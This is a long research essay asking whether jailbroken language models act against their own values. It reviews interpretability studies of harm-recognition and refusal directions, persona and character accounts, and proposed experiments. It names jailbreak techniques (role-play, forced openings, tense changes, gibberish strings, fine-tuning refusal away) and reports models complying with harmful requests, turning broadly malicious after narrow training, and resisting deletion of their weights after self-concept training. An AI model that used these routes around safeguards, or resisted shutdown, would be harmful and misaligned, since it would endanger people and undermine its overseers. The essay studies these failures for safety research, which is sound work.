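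*Accuracy* requires the state to be mostly right about questions the model should be able to answer. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate the difficulty with an earlier probe for truth, which was more than 80% accurate on common facts but only 40% to 60% accurate once the test included negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probe had apparently learned something other than truth that coincided with it in the original data.

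Harm scores have a similar weakness. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from their harmfulness score and tested it on eight categories of unsafe text that differed from the requests they had built it from. It caught 20% to 51% of the text with Qwen2, depending on the category, and 25% to 53% with Llama3. After they added about 50 examples from the category being tested, it caught at least 83% in every category. So the models did carry information that the first detector had missed. But this test used only unsafe text, so it can't show whether the added examples also caused more false alarms.

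*Coherence* requires the state to follow a sentence's content, not its form. Rewording a request shouldn't change the reading, but asking how to prevent a poisoning should give a very different reading from asking how to carry one out. Zhao and colleagues didn't test pairs like that. The nearest evidence counts against coherence, because Wang and colleagues' probes labelled harmless questions as harmful when they had the grammar of harmful ones. Persuasion also lowers the harm score, but it adds reasons for granting the request, and new reasons can properly change a belief.

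*Uniformity* requires the model to represent the belief in the same way across different subjects. The harm signal only partly meets this condition, because the direction for one kind of harm often has little effect on requests about another. In Qwen2, though, subtracting the direction for adult content changed the model's judgment of hateful and violent requests as reliably as subtracting their own directions did. Llama2's directions were more alike than those of the two newer models, and its detector coped better with unfamiliar unsafe text. It caught 80% to 94% in each category, but on another collection it wrongly flagged about 65% of the safe messages. Herrmann and Levinstein say that a model with a piecemeal representation might have beliefs in some sense, but no single internal state would carry them.

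*Use* requires the model to rely on the state as it would on a belief when it produces its output. Researchers can test this by changing the state and checking whether the answers change to match. The harm signal passes one such test, the inversion task, fairly well in the Qwen models and less clearly in Llama. But Herrmann and Levinstein point out that what a system does with a belief depends on its aims. True beliefs help both honest speakers and liars, who use them in opposite ways. A complying model could similarly use its information about harm to make a harmful answer more effective. The signal could therefore meet this condition without making the model more likely to refuse.

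By these four conditions, the harm signal is moderately belief-like, more so in some models than in others. This is only a limited problem for the dissociation reading, because even a state that fully met the conditions would be a belief that the request is harmful, and someone can believe that without having decided against helping.

### People whose knowledge does not guide them

Some people know how they ought to behave but consistently fail to do so. *Preserved Access and Processing of Social Knowledge in a Patient with Acquired Sociopathy Due to Ventromedial Frontal Damage* (Saver and Damasio, 1991) describes a man known as EVR. Surgery for a brain tumour had damaged his ventromedial frontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain near the midline. He had been a successful accountant. After the operation he lost jobs, went bankrupt and divorced twice, although his intelligence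 remained well above average.

Saver and Damasio gave EVR hypothetical social problems. He performed at a normal level or better at suggesting courses of action, foreseeing their consequences, planning how to reach a social goal and reasoning about moral dilemmas. They concluded that he still had his social knowledge and could access it in the laboratory.

EVR's case shows that knowledge about conduct can fail to guide it, as the dissociation reading requires. But EVR could state his knowledge and reason from it, so it wasn't subdoxastic. A defender of the override reading could therefore also claim him as an example, since he had beliefs that he didn't act on. His difficulty was also permanent and affected much of his life, while a jailbroken model normally goes back to refusing once the attack is gone. Finally, the tests compared imagined situations with real ones, which may explain part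 of the gap between his knowledge and his conduct, whereas a chat model both judges a request and complies with it by writing text.

Psychopaths offer a different comparison. In *Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) asked psychopathic offenders, other offenders and healthy people to judge moral dilemmas in which harming someone would bring a greater benefit to others. All three groups thought the harm less permissible when it required physical contact, and the psychopaths' pattern of judgments matched that of the other groups. The researchers concluded that psychopaths understand the difference between right and wrong but don't care about it.

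The psychopathic group was small, and normal answers to stylized dilemmas don't prove that moral understanding is normal in general. Other research had found that psychopaths often fail to distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention.

The comparison to a person who is indifferent to morality suits base models better than jailbroken ones. A base model's hidden states reportedly separate harmful requests from harmless ones, yet it answers most requests of both kinds. A safety-trained model refuses nearly every plainly worded harmful request, so harm affects what it does in a way that it wouldn't for an indifferent person. Someone indifferent to morality also normally cares about other things, such as money or excitement, and it isn't clear that a language model cares about anything.

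### Removing refusal and leaving recognition

If only training connects recognition to refusal, further training should be able to disconnect them. Zhao and colleagues tested this by steering models away from refusal to obtain harmful answers, then training the models on 50 to 400 of these answers, paired with the requests. The models began to accept harmful requests that weren't in the training data, but their harmfulness scores for those requests hardly changed, even with the largest training set.

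The refusal direction also remained after retraining. Zhao and colleagues took two groups of requests that the retrained model accepted, one harmful and one harmless, and compared their average hidden states just before the answer. The difference was still a refusal direction, because adding it to other harmless requests made the model refuse many of them. This effect weakened only slightly with more training. The training therefore seems to have changed how the models respond to harmful requests without changing much about how they represent them.

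The harm score may have survived because the training adjusted the models only to make the harmful answers more likely, which put little pressure on the hidden states at the end of the request. The result shows that a model can start complying without losing its ability to recognize harm, but recognition may still have played a part in refusal before the training.

Still, the override reading does not easily explain this result. Nobody pressured or tricked the retrained models when they answered, so no attack was overriding their values. If a person took a short course and then began helping with crimes, while recognizing them as crimes just as well as before, we would say that the person had stopped caring, or perhaps had never cared.

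Wu, Xie and colleagues reported in *Knowing without Acting* (March 2026) that amplifying harm recognition rarely produced refusal in one of three open models but usually did in the other two.

### Training recognition and refusal together

Chua and colleagues tried the opposite intervention. They designed HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, to make recognition and refusal occur together. For a harmful request, part of the training penalizes the model by the amount

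$$L_h = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

Here *p*<sub>harm</sub> is the cosine between the hidden state at the end of the request and the harmfulness direction, and *p*<sub>ref</sub> is the cosine between the hidden state just before the answer and the refusal direction. Both should reach the target *m*. Suppose the target is 0.5 and a jailbreak leaves the harm value at 0.7 and the refusal value at 0.1. The first term is then zero, the second is 0.4, and training pushes the refusal value up. For harmless requests, a similar penalty pushes both values down to zero or below. HARC applies the same penalties to hidden states from the first 32 tokens of the answer. It also trains the model to write refusals to harmful requests and keeps its answers to harmless requests close to the original ones.

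Chua and colleagues compared HARC with plain fine-tuning on the same data, which trains the model to write refusals but has no penalties on its hidden states. These are the average success rates of four kinds of attack, and the shares of harmless but alarming-sounding XSTest questions that the models refused:

| | Attacks that succeeded, Llama-3.1-8B | Attacks that succeeded, Qwen2.5-7B | Harmless questions refused, Llama-3.1-8B | Harmless questions refused, Qwen2.5-7B |
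|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.0% | 63.2% | 10.9% | 9.1% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 15.7% | 25.7% | 23.9% | 33.9% |
| HARC | 9.2% | 13.3% | 3.5% | 2.6% |

HARC made the models more resistant to attack and less likely to refuse harmless questions, whereas plain fine-tuning increased needless refusals. One would expect this if the original models could already tell harmful requests from harmless ones and HARC made their refusals follow that distinction more closely.

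The evidence that HARC repaired a broken connection is weaker than it looks from the headline numbers, though. Plain fine-tuning accounts for most of the fall in successful attacks. In Llama, almost two-thirds of HARC's further advantage comes from requests disguised as code, which succeeded 45.5% of the time after plain fine-tuning and 29.0% after HARC. Yet these requests barely activate the harmfulness direction, so HARC had little recognition to connect to refusal, as Chua and colleagues acknowledge. HARC also improved only slightly on the original model, where these requests succeeded 35.0% of the time.

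The formula is also limited because it adds two separate penalties, so a model can satisfy it by raising both values without making the refusal value depend on the harm value. The harmfulness and refusal directions did become more alike in the trained layers, but that doesn't establish that one came to cause the other. Any connection HARC does create is easy to break, since an attacker who can retrain the model can undo HARC with about 160 harmful examples.

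### Dispositions without deliberation

*Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (Millière, 2025) gives a philosophical argument for a closely related view. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these norms sometimes conflict. People face such conflicts too, and can often resolve them by deliberating. The philosopher W. D. Ross gave the example of someone who can prevent a serious accident only by breaking a promise. The promise creates a *prima facie* duty, which a stronger duty can override. All things considered, the person ought to prevent the accident, and they can work this out by weighing the two duties.

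Millière argues that current training doesn't give models this ability. It rewards certain kinds of response to certain kinds of prompt, and so creates dispositions that work well on prompts like those in training. When a prompt triggers conflicting dispositions, the one it triggers most strongly determines the answer. An attacker can therefore succeed by framing a request to emphasize helpfulness and play down the harm. Training the model to resist that framing does little to protect it from new ones.

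If Millière is right, a jailbreak doesn't override the model's better judgment, because the model never weighed anything and so never formed one. But his argument only partly fits the dissociation reading. In his account, the disposition to avoid harm is active during an attack and loses to a stronger one, whereas a harm classifier that had lost its connection to action wouldn't compete with other dispositions.

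Millière acknowledges that people also fall for manipulation, but he argues that they do so mostly when stress, time pressure or a heavy workload keeps them from deliberating, and that they resist much better when they stop to think. This suggests that models should also resist better when they reason before answering, but the evidence for that is mixed. Millière found cases in which DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, raised a safety concern in its reasoning and gave a harmful answer anyway. These are individual examples from an old model and don't show how often this happens. He also discusses OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which trains models to reason about written safety policies. This training reduced both harmful answers and needless refusals in o1, although 28% of attacks with the most effective jailbreak techniques still succeeded on one benchmark.

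Some later results suggest that training can instil more than shallow dispositions. Kutasov and colleagues found that training Claude models to give ethical advice improved the models' conduct on a quite different task. Millière expected methods that alter a model's internal representations to increase needless refusals, but HARC reduced them. He also expected such methods to be brittle, and nobody has yet tested HARC against prompts designed to defeat it.

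### Whether the model ever learned the value

*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, a forum post, goes further and argues that models never learned the value. The argument concerns only obviously harmful requests. A model has read enough to know that people condemn helping with them, it was not rewarded for helping, and AI companies have had strong incentives to stop jailbreaks. Yet simple changes to a request, such as translating it into a less common language or putting it in the past tense, have repeatedly worked as jailbreaks. The post concludes that models learned narrow cues that go with refusal in the training data rather than the simple rule against helping people do serious harm.

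One commenter replied that jailbreaks show only that alignment is imperfect, which leaves open how far a model departs from its values and in what contexts. Another argued that some jailbreaks are evidence that the model does have values. These attacks describe unusual circumstances that, if real, would make helping the right thing to do. Such a story should work only on something that responds to moral reasons, so the model may have good morals but be poor at judging strangers.

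This is a good reply for attacks that involve a story, but not for a change of tense or a string of meaningless text, neither of which gives the model any reason to help. If gullibility were the main problem, false moral reasons should be much more effective than equally unusual text without them.

"Learned imperfectly" is a better description than "never learned" if the latter means that models respond only to superficial cues. Kwon's tests showed that refusal depends far more on whether a request is harmful than on whether it contains alarming words. But the model could have imperfectly learned either a value or a habit of refusing, since both could produce the same pattern of refusals and failures.

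### A connection that holds only in some contexts

The main objection to the dissociation reading is that the harm signal can affect whether a model refuses. Adding the harmfulness direction makes some models refuse harmless requests, and Kwon partly restored refusal during a forced opening by adding a harm direction to the answer.

But a harm signal can fail to affect behavior during a jailbreak and still affect it in other contexts. A driver might always stop at red lights but cross against them on foot. The driver recognizes red equally well in both cases, but stops for it only when driving. The evidence rules out a harm signal that never leads to refusal, at least in models that reliably refuse plain requests. It is compatible with a signal that leads to refusal in some contexts and not in others. Stich's subdoxastic states are similar, since stored grammar has effects, but only on a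 narrow range of tasks.

This version of the dissociation reading fits some attacks well. Under role-play, little of the harm signal remains by the time the answer begins. With a full-strength forced opening, the small Qwen models show little sign of a strong pull towards refusal.

The dissociation reading fits badly where refusal and compliance are closely balanced, as in Llama-2 under a forced opening or Qwen2.5-1.5B under a weaker one. In these cases the harm signal still seems to push the model toward refusal, but something stronger sometimes outweighs it. A defender can still deny that the signal is a judgment, but has to give up the claim that it is cut off from action.

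The models Zhao and colleagues tested refused less often without the formatting markers that follow a request. Those markers have no bearing on whether anyone should help, so refusal that depends on them looks more like a trained response than a value. Defenders of the override reading might reply that human values depend on context too. They do, and some people are scrupulous with friends and ruthless in business, but a person who behaves differently at work can usually give some reason for it, even a bad one. However, the models still refused most harmful requests without the markers, so most of their refusals don't depend on that particular cue.

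## The case that there is no unified self

The override and dissociation readings both assume that the model is a single thing that recognizes harm and then complies, but they disagree about what the recognition amounts to. The no-unified-self reading drops this assumption. It can rest on either of two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that a model's knowledge is *fragmented*, so that different parts of it guide different tasks. The second is that a network and the characters it produces are different subjects, so the network may recognize the harm while a character complies.

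### Knowledge that is available only for some tasks

Many people can't think of an English word that ends in "mt", but if asked whether "dreamt" does, they say yes at once. It would be misleading to say simply that they know, or don't know, that "dreamt" ends in "mt". In *Fragmentation and Information Access* (2021), the philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo argue that a full description of a mind has to specify what information is available to it for each purpose. The information about "dreamt" is available for checking the word but not for coming up with it.

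Jailbroken models seem to fit this description. In Yong and Bach's reasoning models, information about harm was nearly always available for answering a question about safety, but it often did not guide the answers to the requests themselves. Under role-play, too, most of the harm signal has faded by the time the answer begins.

Fragmentation is a problem for the override reading because a better judgment takes everything relevant into account, and the model can't weigh information about harm that isn't available for the task of writing the answer. But fragmentation doesn't remove the self. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that a street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He used different parts of this inconsistent picture on different occasions, but he was still one person. A fragmented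 model could likewise be one subject with badly organized knowledge. This is close to the dissociation reading, except that each fragment might be a genuine belief. To show that there is no single subject, a defender of the no-unified-self reading needs the claim about networks and characters.

### The author and the character

Suppose a novelist writes a scene in which a poisoner kills a dinner guest. She knows that the murder is wrong, and she uses that knowledge to make the poisoner frightening. Neither of them acts against their own values, because the novelist kills no one and the poisoner has no qualms about killing. But someone who could see only the novelist's brain activity and her manuscript would find clear recognition of harm followed by a harmful act, and might conclude that one of them had.

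If language models work like this, harm recognition should survive a successful jailbreak, because the network needs to represent harm to write either a convincing villain or a character who refuses.

But a jailbroken model's instructions may work in real life, like the poison recipe the actor reads on stage. If the network is an author who objects to helping poisoners, it acts against its values when it writes real instructions in a poisoner's voice. So the comparison defeats the override reading only if the network doesn't object, or isn't the kind of thing that could.

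In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) call the network, together with the process that picks each next word, a *simulator*, and the characters it produces *simulacra*. They argue that a character can at least appear to have beliefs and goals, but the simulator has none, not even simulated ones. They conclude that jailbreaks don't expose the model's true voice or an entity with its own agenda, because neither exists.

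Shanahan and colleagues also doubt that the simulator settles on one character. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which a chatbot agrees to think of an object and the user tries to guess it. If the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its earlier answers. But if the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, because it had never chosen one. They think the chatbot's character likewise remains a range of possible characters that narrows as the conversation goes on.

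On this account, nothing in the network corresponds to the author in the comparison. The network's harm signal helps produce a character but isn't a judgment the network holds. The argument is mainly about base models, though, and the case for a persisting self rests on what later training adds.

### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extended the idea to trained chat models in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post from Anthropic. In their account, a base model learns to simulate many characters because it has to predict what people with different beliefs and aims would write, and later training refines one of those characters, the Assistant. They are wary of attributing beliefs or values to the network but think it makes sense to attribute them to the Assistant, as one does with a character in a story.

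Part of their evidence is *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it malicious in general. For example, models trained to write insecure code have produced statements about wanting to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of character would behave as the training examples do. Someone who slips security holes into other people's code is probably malicious in other ways too, so the training shifts the Assistant towards that sort of character. When the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the same code doesn't have this effect, because writing it on request isn't a sign of malice.

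Under the persona selection model, different jailbreaks may work in different ways. A role-play may bring out another character. A forced opening keeps the Assistant but makes it one that has already agreed to help, so the most consistent continuation is one in which it helps. Nonsense strings found by a search procedure are harder to explain, since it is implausible that gibberish in a request would make the Assistant more willing to help. Marks and colleagues think these strings exploit bugs in the network and corrupt its portrayal of the Assistant, which they compare to changing what a character does by intoxicating the story's author.

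This is an alternative to the override reading of the same attacks, on which the string acts like a drug that loosens the inhibitions of the one whose values are at stake. On this reading, the drug affects the author, while the values at stake are the character's. If a drunk novelist has a gentle character commit a murder, it is more natural to say that the novelist got the character wrong than that the character acted against her better judgment. Marks and colleagues don't test this idea, and part of their explanation is more ordinary. Researchers often choose these strings because they make the model begin its answer by agreeing, after which the attack works much like a forced opening.

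Marks and colleagues explain some apparent fragmentation in a similar way. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it confirmed the sum in its reasoning, began its answer by denying it, and then corrected itself. They suspect that the network was combining two inconsistent traits of the Assistant, a habit of answering "No" to such questions and a good knowledge of arithmetic.

They are unsure whether there is an agent behind the Assistant. On the *shoggoth* view, named after a fictional monster, the network is an alien agent that wears the Assistant as a mask. A jailbroken model would then have a unified self, but not one with the Assistant's values. On the *operating system* view, the network has no aims of its own, and all the agency belongs to the characters it runs. A view between these two is that a simple mechanism might choose which character appears. For example, if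 a developer trains a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, the network could learn to play a liar, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020. In the second case, the model would conceal something it knows even though none of its characters lies.

When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued with what looked like the end of a data file, as a base model might. This is some evidence against a hidden agent with stable aims, which would presumably have behaved more consistently.

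Another test suggests the opposite. Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a probability problem and a request for help poisoning a city's water. They stopped the message just before the result and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the user's text. It wrote the result that led to the probability problem 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the trained model favoured results that led to tasks the Assistant prefers, while the base model typically gave both results about equal probability.

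These words were the user's, so an aversion that was only part of the Assistant's character shouldn't have affected them. The network may have acquired the Assistant's preferences itself, or the Assistant's traits may leak into whatever the network writes. Either way, the network is less separate from the Assistant than a novelist is from a character.

### Whether role-play changes what a model represents

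If the network resembles a novelist, playing a character should change what it writes without changing what it takes to be true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black tested this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), using 15 historical characters, some of them real people such as Darwin and others typical figures of a period. They collected false claims that the character would have believed, such as the claim that an invisible ether carries light. They then used a truth probe to score the claims on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

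Training Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers written in character made it identify as the character 98% of the time, but the character's false beliefs rose by only 0.05 on the truth scale. Sturgeon and colleagues also had the model assert one of these beliefs, then either challenged it or asked a follow-up question whose answer depended on the belief. They ran the same tests after a more thorough form of character training, which includes written principles and self-descriptions, and on a model with emergent misalignment.

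| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in truth score of false claims | Stood by the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Thorough character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

A model that learns to answer as Darwin is rather like a novelist who writes in Darwin's voice without believing in the ether. Emergent misalignment looks more like a change in the novelist's own beliefs, even though the misaligned model gave clearly misaligned answers to only 6% of general questions.

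The comparison is less exact than it looks because the rows use different claims. The characters' claims were beliefs of their period, while the rise of 0.28 is for statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible. The probe may also measure how plausible a statement sounds. The period beliefs scored 0.43 after the training on answers in character, though that training had raised their score by only 0.05. The experiment also concerns truth rather than harm, and a model playing a role could still track which claims are true while its attitude to harming people changed, or the reverse.

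In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found much larger changes. They gave Gemma 3 27B ready-made conversations, including one in which the chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. A probe for factual answers kept working on general science questions, but on questions related to the conversation it scored false answers as more factual than true ones. When the model argued both sides of whether it was conscious, the scores swung back and forth with the side it was playing.

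The two studies differ in their models, characters and questions, so it is hard to say which difference matters most. Lampinen and colleagues found that explicit fiction, such as a story about a civilization inside the sun, hardly changed the model's representations. This fits the view that the model is like an author who stays separate from her characters. The large reversals came when the conversation presented the false claims as the chatbot's own. Lampinen and colleagues still interpret these reversals as role-play, not as changes of belief. But if the representation of truth follows the role, there is less reason to suppose that an author behind the role still represents the claims as false.

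They also found that a direction separating ethical answers from unethical ones reversed after they told the model it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. They acknowledge that this direction might only track which answer the model is likely to give.

Whether a model has values depends more on its evaluations than on the facts it represents. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, gave Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks and recorded which it chose to do. They used the choices to estimate how much the model favoured each of 6,000 tasks, and trained a probe to predict these preferences from its hidden states. They wanted to find representations that evaluate something (in their example, ice cream as good) rather than only describe it (ice cream as cold). Harm recognition could be either an evaluation or a description.

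They then wrote answers for the model, fulfilling 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones on the same topics. The harmful answers scored 4.52 lower than the harmless ones when the model was in its usual role as the Assistant, but 1.15 higher when a prompt gave it an evil character. To check whether the wording of the conversation could explain this reversal, Gilg and colleagues also trained a probe on a separate model that encodes the content of a text. On that probe, the harmful answers scored 3.23 lower in the Assistant role and 1.01 lower with the evil character.

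Steering with the preference direction changed the model's choices. When the researchers added the direction to one task and subtracted it from the other, the model chose the first task about 99% of the time, compared with about 1% when they reversed the signs. The same direction, learned from the Assistant's choices, also steered the choices of six other characters, moving the average from about 5% to 95%.

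The characters seem to share some machinery for evaluating tasks, but its evaluations differ depending on which character is speaking. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of one set of preferences behind all the characters. These differences are stronger evidence for the no-unified-self reading than anything about truth. If a jailbreak installs a character that favours harm, the model can still recognize harm without having a contrary evaluation for the jailbreak to override.

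The results are more mixed in a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B. The preference probe predicted the model's choices well, but steering along the probe's direction didn't control them. The researchers also compared the Assistant with a sadistic character created in this model through training rather than a prompt. A probe for one character's preferences was almost useless for the other's. Characters in larger models may therefore share less than they do in Gemma.

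### Holding the Assistant in place

If a jailbreak works by replacing the Assistant, keeping the Assistant in place should stop it. Lu and colleagues looked for a direction in a model's activations that tracks how far it is acting as the Assistant. They had three open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, play 275 characters ranging from a consultant to a ghost. For each model, they subtracted the mean activations for answers in character from the mean for ordinary answers, and called the resulting direction the *Assistant Axis*.

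Jailbreaks that gave the models a harmful persona succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time, while the same questions without the persona produced harmful answers at most 4.5% of the time. Lu and colleagues then set a minimum for each hidden state's score along the axis:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

Here *h* is the hidden state, *v* is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the state's score along that axis, and *τ* is the minimum score. If the minimum is 5, the edit adds 2*v* to a state that scores 3, which raises its score to 5, and leaves a state that scores 7 unchanged.

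In the two models where Lu and colleagues tested this, the edit cut harmful answers by nearly 60% with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They chose the layers and the minimum that did best on these same tests, so the figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Still, an edit that merely disrupted the model should have hurt its other abilities too. In a related experiment, models pushed towards the Assistant mostly stayed on the subject and gave a harmless answer instead of refusing. For example, when asked as an eco-extremist how to disrupt businesses, the edited model suggested boycotts.

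Moving away from the Assistant doesn't by itself make a model harmful. Models playing an angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Lu and colleagues conclude that distance from the Assistant makes harmful characters possible, and that training ties models to the Assistant "only loosely".

### Who the subject would be

If the network and its characters can differ, someone who says that a model acted against "its" values has to specify what "it" refers to. David Chalmers considers several candidates in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025). The abstract model is a poor candidate because it behaves very differently in different conversations. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because one conversation may move between data centres and one processor may handle many conversations. Chalmers favours the *thread*,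 a series of stretches of processing that each continue the conversation from the one before. A thread can continue even if the company switches models partway through.

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) prefer to count a new subject when the model changes, because a new model has to rebuild all its internal states from the written transcript. They take seriously the *virtual instance*, one model's run through one conversation, and add two candidates based on *personas*, by which they mean stable characters with fairly coherent beliefs, values and traits. On the *instance-persona* view, a mind is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active. On the *model-persona* view, a mind is the machinery in the model that produces that persona, in whichever conversation the persona appears.

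Jonathan Birch thinks that no subject lasts through a conversation. One reply may come from a data center in Vancouver and the next from one in Virginia, with little but the transcript to connect them. Keeling and Street (2026) disagree in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. They think a character arises from the interaction between the user and the model, so it can survive a change of hardware as long as its apparent memories and attitudes carry over.

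| View | What the subject is | What happens when a jailbreak brings out a new persona |
|---|---|---|
| Thread (Chalmers) | The linked processing of a whole conversation | One subject changes character |
| Virtual instance | One model's run through a conversation | One subject changes character |
| Instance-persona | The part of a conversation with one persona | A second subject takes over |
| Model-persona | The machinery behind one persona | A second subject takes over, and may appear in other conversations too |
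| Realism about characters (Keeling and Street) | The character in the conversation | Depends on how much of the character carries over |
| No lasting subject (Birch) | At most something briefer than the conversation | There was no lasting subject to begin with |

The override reading is possible on the thread and virtual instance views, because the same subject is present before and during the attack. On the persona views, it fails for any jailbreak that replaces the Assistant, because the persona that acts is not the persona that holds the values.

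Beckmann and Butlin don't choose between these views, but they raise a good objection to counting two subjects. Phineas Gage, a railway worker, became a very different man after an iron rod passed through his brain, but he kept his memories, and people generally regard him as one person who changed. A new persona similarly has access to the internal states that the model formed under the old one. In a small experiment, they took a conversation that had led Qwen 3 32B to present itself as a conscious being and edited the stored states from its earlier answers, moving them towards the Assistant without changing the text. Asked ten times who it was, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited one called itself a language model every time. So the persona depends partly on internal states carried forward from earlier answers, which is a closer connection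 than a shared transcript.

Keeling and Street's argument is directly relevant to the comparison with an author. They describe two friends playing Dungeons & Dragons, one as a ruthless queen and the other as a bard. An observer could predict the game by attributing beliefs and desires to the queen and the bard. But the players' own beliefs and desires predict it at least as well, and also explain what happens when someone breaks character, so there is no need to suppose four minds. With a chatbot, Keeling and Street think there is no player behind the character, because the network outside the chat format doesn't behave like something with a coherent psychology. They conclude that the character itself plausibly has the mind.

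If they are right, the harm recognition that survives in a jailbroken network belongs to the character or to nobody, so it isn't an author's disapproval. Their argument depends on the view that to have a mind is to be best predicted as having one, which many philosophers reject. The coin-toss result is also awkward for their claim that the network has no psychology apart from its character.

A model's self-concept is also easy to change. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained each of five open models on 1,200 short dialogues that described what "I" refers to without expressing any preference. Models that learned to identify with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to delete those weights. Models that learned to identify with one running process became 52 points more likely to object to ending it, and other versions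 of the training had similar effects. The models seem to have had no firm idea of what "I" referred to before this training, but the idea they acquired guided choices that the training had never mentioned.

### How much unity a self needs

People can also be badly divided. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the two halves of the brain, and in experiments some of these patients use one hand to pick out an object they say they haven't seen. EVR, the accountant with frontal brain damage, could reason well about social life but managed his own badly. We don't usually conclude that these people have no self. Most people sometimes fail to act on what they recognize, so a gap between recognition and action isn't enough to show that someone has no self.

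A defender of the no-unified-self reading can reply that people have other sources of unity. A person has one body and a continuous memory, and has to live with the results of what every part of them does. A model has something like this within a conversation, where later processing draws on earlier internal states, but normally much less between conversations. This is a fair point, but it shows only that models have less unity than people, not that they have none.

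Even human minds can be more or less unified. Thomas Nagel argued that a patient whose brain halves have been separated may not have any whole number of minds. The useful question about a jailbroken model is whether it is unified enough for "its own values" to refer to anything. By default, the models that Lu and colleagues tested were quite consistent and gave harmful answers to very few plain questions. But a paragraph of role-play often undid this consistency, and a person who gave criminals real help whenever someone asked them to play a criminal would hold their values rather weakly.

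The Assistant does resist displacement to some extent. In one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, a jailbreak made Qwen 3 32B play a broker who deals in inside information. As the user asked for ordinary explanations, the model's score on the Assistant Axis rose back to its normal range, though nobody had told it to stop playing the broker. The model had consistently answered earlier unethical questions, but when the user then asked how to get a fake passport, it refused half the time.

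This can support the override reading if we identify the evaluative self, in Watson's sense, with the Assistant. On this interpretation, a role-play attack displaces the Assistant, and the model returns to its values when the pressure eases or when researchers hold the Assistant in place. Lu and colleagues' edit would then work like an antidote that lets a drugged person behave like themselves again.

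There are two problems with this. First, weakness of will requires the Assistant to be present and judging against the answer while the model writes it, so a jailbreak that displaces the Assistant doesn't override its judgment. Second, the Assistant may not be the only character with this kind of stability. Beckmann and Butlin cite evidence that models trained on quite different kinds of bad advice end up with much the same "evil" persona, and that a model which has entered it during a conversation is hard to steer back. If returning to a character and resisting displacement were enough to make it the model's self, some models would have two selves.

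The override reading is stronger when the Assistant remains underneath a role. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish shallow roles from personas that have taken over more completely. An Assistant playing the villain Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, while a model that has more fully become Voldemort doesn't. Some successful jailbreaks may fall in between, leaving enough of the Assistant to object but too little to make the model refuse. The coin-toss result makes this more plausible, since the Assistant's preferences affected text that wasn't in its voice.

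Gilg and colleagues' results are also consistent with this. The evil character favoured harmful answers by much less than the Assistant had disfavoured them (1.15 against 4.52). Some of the Assistant's aversion may have survived and partly cancelled the evil character's preference. But the prompt may also have produced a character with a fairly weak preference for harm, and a probe trained on the Assistant's preferences is somewhat biased towards finding them.

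## Experiments that would tell the readings apart

Most experiments so far fit more than one reading, because researchers designed them to find out how jailbreaks work, not whether a jailbroken model acts against its own values. An experiment can separate two readings only if some possible result is likely under one and unlikely under the other. Six experiments could produce such results, and researchers have already carried out parts of them.

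In all of these experiments, researchers have to take measurements while the model is writing its answer to find out whether anything opposes that answer. Measuring the harm signal at the request isn't enough, because that signal automatically survives a forced opening.

### When harm and "I should not" come apart

The override reading requires the model to judge that it shouldn't comply, but most existing probes detect only whether a request is harmful. Models usually judge that they should refuse harmful requests and comply with harmless ones, so researchers need requests that break this pattern. For example, a model may well conclude that it should help a vet who asks what dose will end a dying dog's life, even though the dose is lethal. Revealing the answer to a puzzle is harmless, but a model that has agreed to keep it secret may conclude that it shouldn't tell a player who asks.

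Researchers would first ask the model for its verdict on each request. They would then train one probe to detect harm and another to detect the verdict "I should not do this", balancing each set of examples so that neither probe could rely on the other's feature. They would then jailbreak the model and see which signals remained as it complied. Both signals should remain if the override reading is right, but only the harm signal should if the dissociation reading is right. On the no-unified-self reading, the verdict should depend on which character is answering.

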